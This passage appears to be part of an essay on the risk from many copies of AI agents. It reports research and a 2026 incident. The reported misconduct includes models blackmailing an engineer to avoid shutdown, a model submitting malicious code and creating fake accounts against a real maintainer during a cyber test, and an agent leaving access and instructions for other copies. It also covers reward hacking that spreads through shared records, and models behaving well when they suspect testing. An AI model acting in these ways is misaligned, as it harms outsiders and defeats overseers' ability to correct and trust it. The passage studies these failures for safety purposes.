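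Whether copies share a flaw matters most when a catastrophe requires many agents. If it requires 1,000, independent copies will practically never cause it, while copies with a shared flaw still have a one in 10,000 chance of causing it. Copies of a flawed model would not have to find accomplices, as human terrorists do, because they would all have the same flaw.

The effects of good training spread just as completely. A drug that made people more moral would still miss more than 80 million people if it reached 99% of the population, but a developer can replace every copy of a model that it runs itself, though not the copies that other people run from published or stolen weights.

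### Training a model to behave well

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, some of its own Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models out of such behaviour.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those used in testing, but this helped only a little. Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better. They then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misconduct in three tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are words or parts of words.

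| Training material | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's "constitution", a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

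Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test and training it to give advice produced equally good test scores, but the model trained to give advice behaved best overall in a broader automated assessment. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on the test because the score improves while much of the misconduct remains but goes unseen.

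They think the older models misbehaved because their safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in other situations the models fell back on what they had learned from the internet about how AI behaves, including from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name. Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

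Good examples alone don't determine which values a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended character, then trained both on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values.

These effects are much larger than any drug had on people in the moral bioenhancement experiments, though the tests are hardly comparable. Anthropic was also testing its own models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, and they say that a score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

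### The July 2026 incident

That summer, a model attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI was measuring how well models could break into simulated company networks. According to its *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI made 122 attempts with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

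In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to get into the simulated network and turned to a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers went back to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

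With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not described an attack as harmful and outside its task, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. The direct instruction worked far better than evidence that someone would get hurt, which is worrying because an agent will meet situations its instructions don't cover.

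Mythos 5 could often give the right answer but did not act on it. Persson and Savulescu hoped to close the same gap between belief and action in people. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) had described a milder version, in which models cheated on tasks but disavowed cheating when asked. An interview is therefore a poor test of an AI agent's character.

The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was not in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that would let it carry on. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no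 access to its details. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in separate incidents during its own tests.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

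Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in only 0.3%. If the last figure reflects better values, Anthropic lowered p about 200-fold in one update. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, which may be why they behaved well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because of practical obstacles, so a more capable version with the same motives might have delivered one.

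The incident also shows how similarly copies can behave. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Separate runs were also not always isolated. iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 agent left account access for other agents taking the same test, and later left them written instructions.

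In normal use the filters would have been on. Anthropic responded that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also influence one another through their ordinary work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Each agent got a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

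When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's code. An automatic system marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems were probably easier to cheat on. A cleaner experiment planted the cheat in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for an older model, gpt-4.1. The starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna was high because the instructions in this experiment said that code passing the tests would be accepted, which was enough by itself to make many agents cheat.

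Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% after the first exposure to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Here one agent's conduct affects another's, although the risk formula assumes it doesn't. The next table uses the figures for gpt-4.1 to show how much this matters. It gives the chance that an agent cheats after looking at all its teammates' work before starting its own, assuming that each teammate has a 9% chance of cheating and that the automatic check accepts every cheat.

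| Teammates whose work the agent sees | Chance that it cheats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 30 | 81% |

If agents were independent, the figure in every row would be 9%. As in an AI race, p rises with N, but here there is no rivalry. The calculation also suggests that dividing the agents into small teams that don't see each other's work would lower p without retraining or removing any agents, though the teams couldn't build on each other's good work either.

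Catching cheats only partly prevented more cheating. In one experiment, a copy of gpt-5.6-luna reviewed the work of other copies and approved only one of 172 cheats. Nearly all of the cheats were labeled "rejected" in the record, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat there copied it. A model can reliably recognize cheating as a reviewer and still cheat as a worker, so copies may be useful for checking each other even though they have the same weights.

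Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. In teams with one cheater whose code had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Honest agents that speak up also protect the agents around them, which looks a little like the herd immunity that Gibson hoped for among people.

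The cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The cheating spread through what the agents could read, and their weights never changed. It could become permanent if a developer later trained a model on the accepted work.

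Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Training can evidently make agents resist copying cheats, although Claude's developer may not always succeed. As Vaid notes, Hu and colleagues found in another 2026 study that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Other researchers have begun to study conformity and collusion among AI agents. Vaid describes work by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Human whistleblowers can at least go to someone outside the group.

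### How much models differ

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker of AI safety risks on 1 December. It also tests models privately for AI companies, but says that it pays for the public tests itself. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, and the results vary enormously. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

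| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. If agents cheated independently, the chance that at least one of about 123 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra cheats would equal the chance that a single copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash does. A company could therefore reduce cheating more by switching models than by running a tenth as many agents.

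The numbers depend on the test as well as the model. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, at 11%. The same model's rate in Gray Swan's tracker was 4.1%. On CheatBench, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came next at 39%, and Grok had the highest reported rate, at 78%. One of the researchers said that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. A model's p therefore depends partly on how people use it.

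### From small misdeeds to catastrophe

Cheating on a programming test could not have destroyed civilization, and the agents in these experiments showed no sign of having that aim. They broke rules to finish a task, which puts the danger closer to Torres's "error" than to "terror", although the attack on the software project was deliberate. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to be catastrophic. The agents therefore do not count as holders in the risk formula, and their cheating rates are not values of p for a catastrophe.

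The experiments are still useful for finding out how misconduct starts and which remedies work. Small misdeeds may also lead to larger ones. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in unrelated tasks.

A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee good behaviour when more is at stake. Gray Swan lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that cheat least, with a rate below 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the same model attempted attacks on outsiders in 32% of their simulated runs. It stated in 89% of those runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The attacks still broke its instructions, but it might act differently in a real network.

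According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI itself complained in a 2025 report that many staged tests relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. Researchers who run these tests answered that extreme scenarios show what a model can do, even if they don't prove it would do so in ordinary use. The newer work is more rigorous. Vaid, for example, wrote down the predictions and analysis for each experiment in advance, and compared agents that saw identical code with different labels.

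More rigour doesn't solve the problem of rare events. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no attacks in 300 simulated runs, but its true attack rate in such scenarios could still be as high as about 1%. Suppose a company's agents perform a million long tasks a year, and the company wants the yearly risk of catastrophe to be below 1%. If the tasks are independent, the chance per task has to be below about one in 100 million, and showing this by testing would take roughly 300 million runs without a failure.

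Even that many runs might not reveal a flaw that all the copies share. If only a rare kind of situation triggers the flaw, tests that don't include that situation will miss it, and the copies could all fail when the situation first occurs in the real world.
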